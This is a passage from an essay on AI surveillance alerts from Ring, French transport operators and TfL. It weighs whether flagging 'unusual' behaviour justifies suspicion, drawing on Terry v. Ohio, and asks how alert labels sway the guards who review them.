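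These are company claims, not test results. They are somewhat plausible, because a vision-language model can describe someone trying a car door differently from someone walking past it. But in the tests of definition following, models often flagged events the user had not asked for, and "threat" is vaguer than most of the definitions in those tests. A buyer would need to know what the software flags as a threat, who decided that, and how often it wrongly flags a neighbour or a meter reader.

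Ring now sells features based on both definitions in one app. Unusual Event Alert responds to departures from routine, and Active Warnings responds to apparent danger. Both could miss a thief who behaves like a courier.

### When does unusual conduct justify suspicion?

American law has dealt with a version of this question since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In 1963, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop, looking in the window and returning to talk. They made about a dozen trips in all, and a third man joined them for a while. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped all three, patted down their clothes and found guns on two of them.

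The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that an officer may briefly stop and pat down a person whose unusual conduct leads the officer to reasonably conclude, based on experience, that "criminal activity may be afoot" and that the person may be armed and dangerous. The officer must be able to point to specific facts and explain what follows from them, rather than rely on a hunch.

Unusual conduct is therefore a premise, and an officer needs some further knowledge to infer a possible crime from it. McFadden's came from decades of police work, including 30 years of looking for shoplifters and pickpockets in that part of the city. A detector could have estimated one term of the likelihood ratio, how rarely ordinary people walk back and forth like that. McFadden also had some idea of the other term, how often robbers do.

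Each act in the case was ordinary. Chief Justice Earl Warren remarked that shop windows "are made to be looked in". A detector that scored each look separately would have flagged nothing. One that tracked the men throughout might have flagged the repetition, but it might equally have flagged two people waiting for a late friend. The behaviour detection officers at American airports also looked for departures from a baseline, and their agency could not show that those departures indicated a threat.

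*Terry* limits what American police may do to a person. It doesn't regulate which clips a program may show a guard, and it doesn't bind homeowners or the authorities in Paris and London. Its reasoning is still useful because it separates observing that something is unusual from judging that someone is dangerous.

### Does an alert only direct attention?

Defenders of these systems can reply that an alert is not an accusation. The Comité d’évaluation calls the French software an aid to decision-making that does not replace people, and TfL states that its system "does not make decisions for staff". A guard who looks at a screen for a few seconds intrudes on a person far less than one who searches them, so looking should require less justification. Rarity may be a reasonable ground for looking if the guard applies proper standards before acting.

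In one French case, the software reported someone in a railway tunnel closed to the public. A video operator looked at the live picture, saw the offence and called a security team. The official report of the offence names the operator but not the software, on the grounds that a person had made the finding.

The objection is that an alert also conveys a judgement. If it is labelled "suspicious", the software or its designer has already made the inference that *Terry* leaves to the officer, and the guard starts by looking for evidence that the label is right. Critics describe software on the French market in these terms. La Quadrature du Net (2025) writes that it detects situations "perceived as suspicious or risky".

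Descriptions of these systems easily slip from "unusual" to "suspicious". In its launch announcement, quoted in eWeek's *Ring Rolls Out AI-Powered Security Tools and Hub-Free Sensors*, Ring referred to activity that "may be out of the ordinary". Later that month, Ring (2026) promised that its cameras would learn what was normal for a home and "alert you to what matters". The headline of T3's *Your Ring doorbell just got an AI upgrade* describes the same software as one that "warns you about suspicious events". TfL made a similar slip when it named one of its triggers "Arms raised, acts of aggression", although the software could detect only the raised arms.

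Operators in France disagreed about whether an alert should mark the person or object on the picture. Their software gave the type of event but no such mark. The RATP would have liked one, while the SNCF preferred to do without it so that staff would examine the picture without being influenced by the software. This is a sensible precaution, but staff still received the type of event before they looked.

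How much that matters depends on the alert's name. A guard can quickly check "person on the track" against the picture, but "aggression" is a conclusion, and a guard looking at two people with their arms in the air may find it hard to disregard. The defence is therefore much stronger for the French zones than for an alert that is labelled as a threat.

It hardly applies to Active Warnings. eWeek reports that for customers who pay for Ring's guard service, the camera can play its deterrent message to the person at the door before a live agent has finished reviewing the footage.

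Researchers could measure the effect of the wording by showing guards the same clips labelled "unusual", "suspicious" or "person standing at door", and counting how often the guards chose to send someone. If the "suspicious" label led to more patrols but no more discovered offences, it would be influencing the guards' decisions without giving them useful information.
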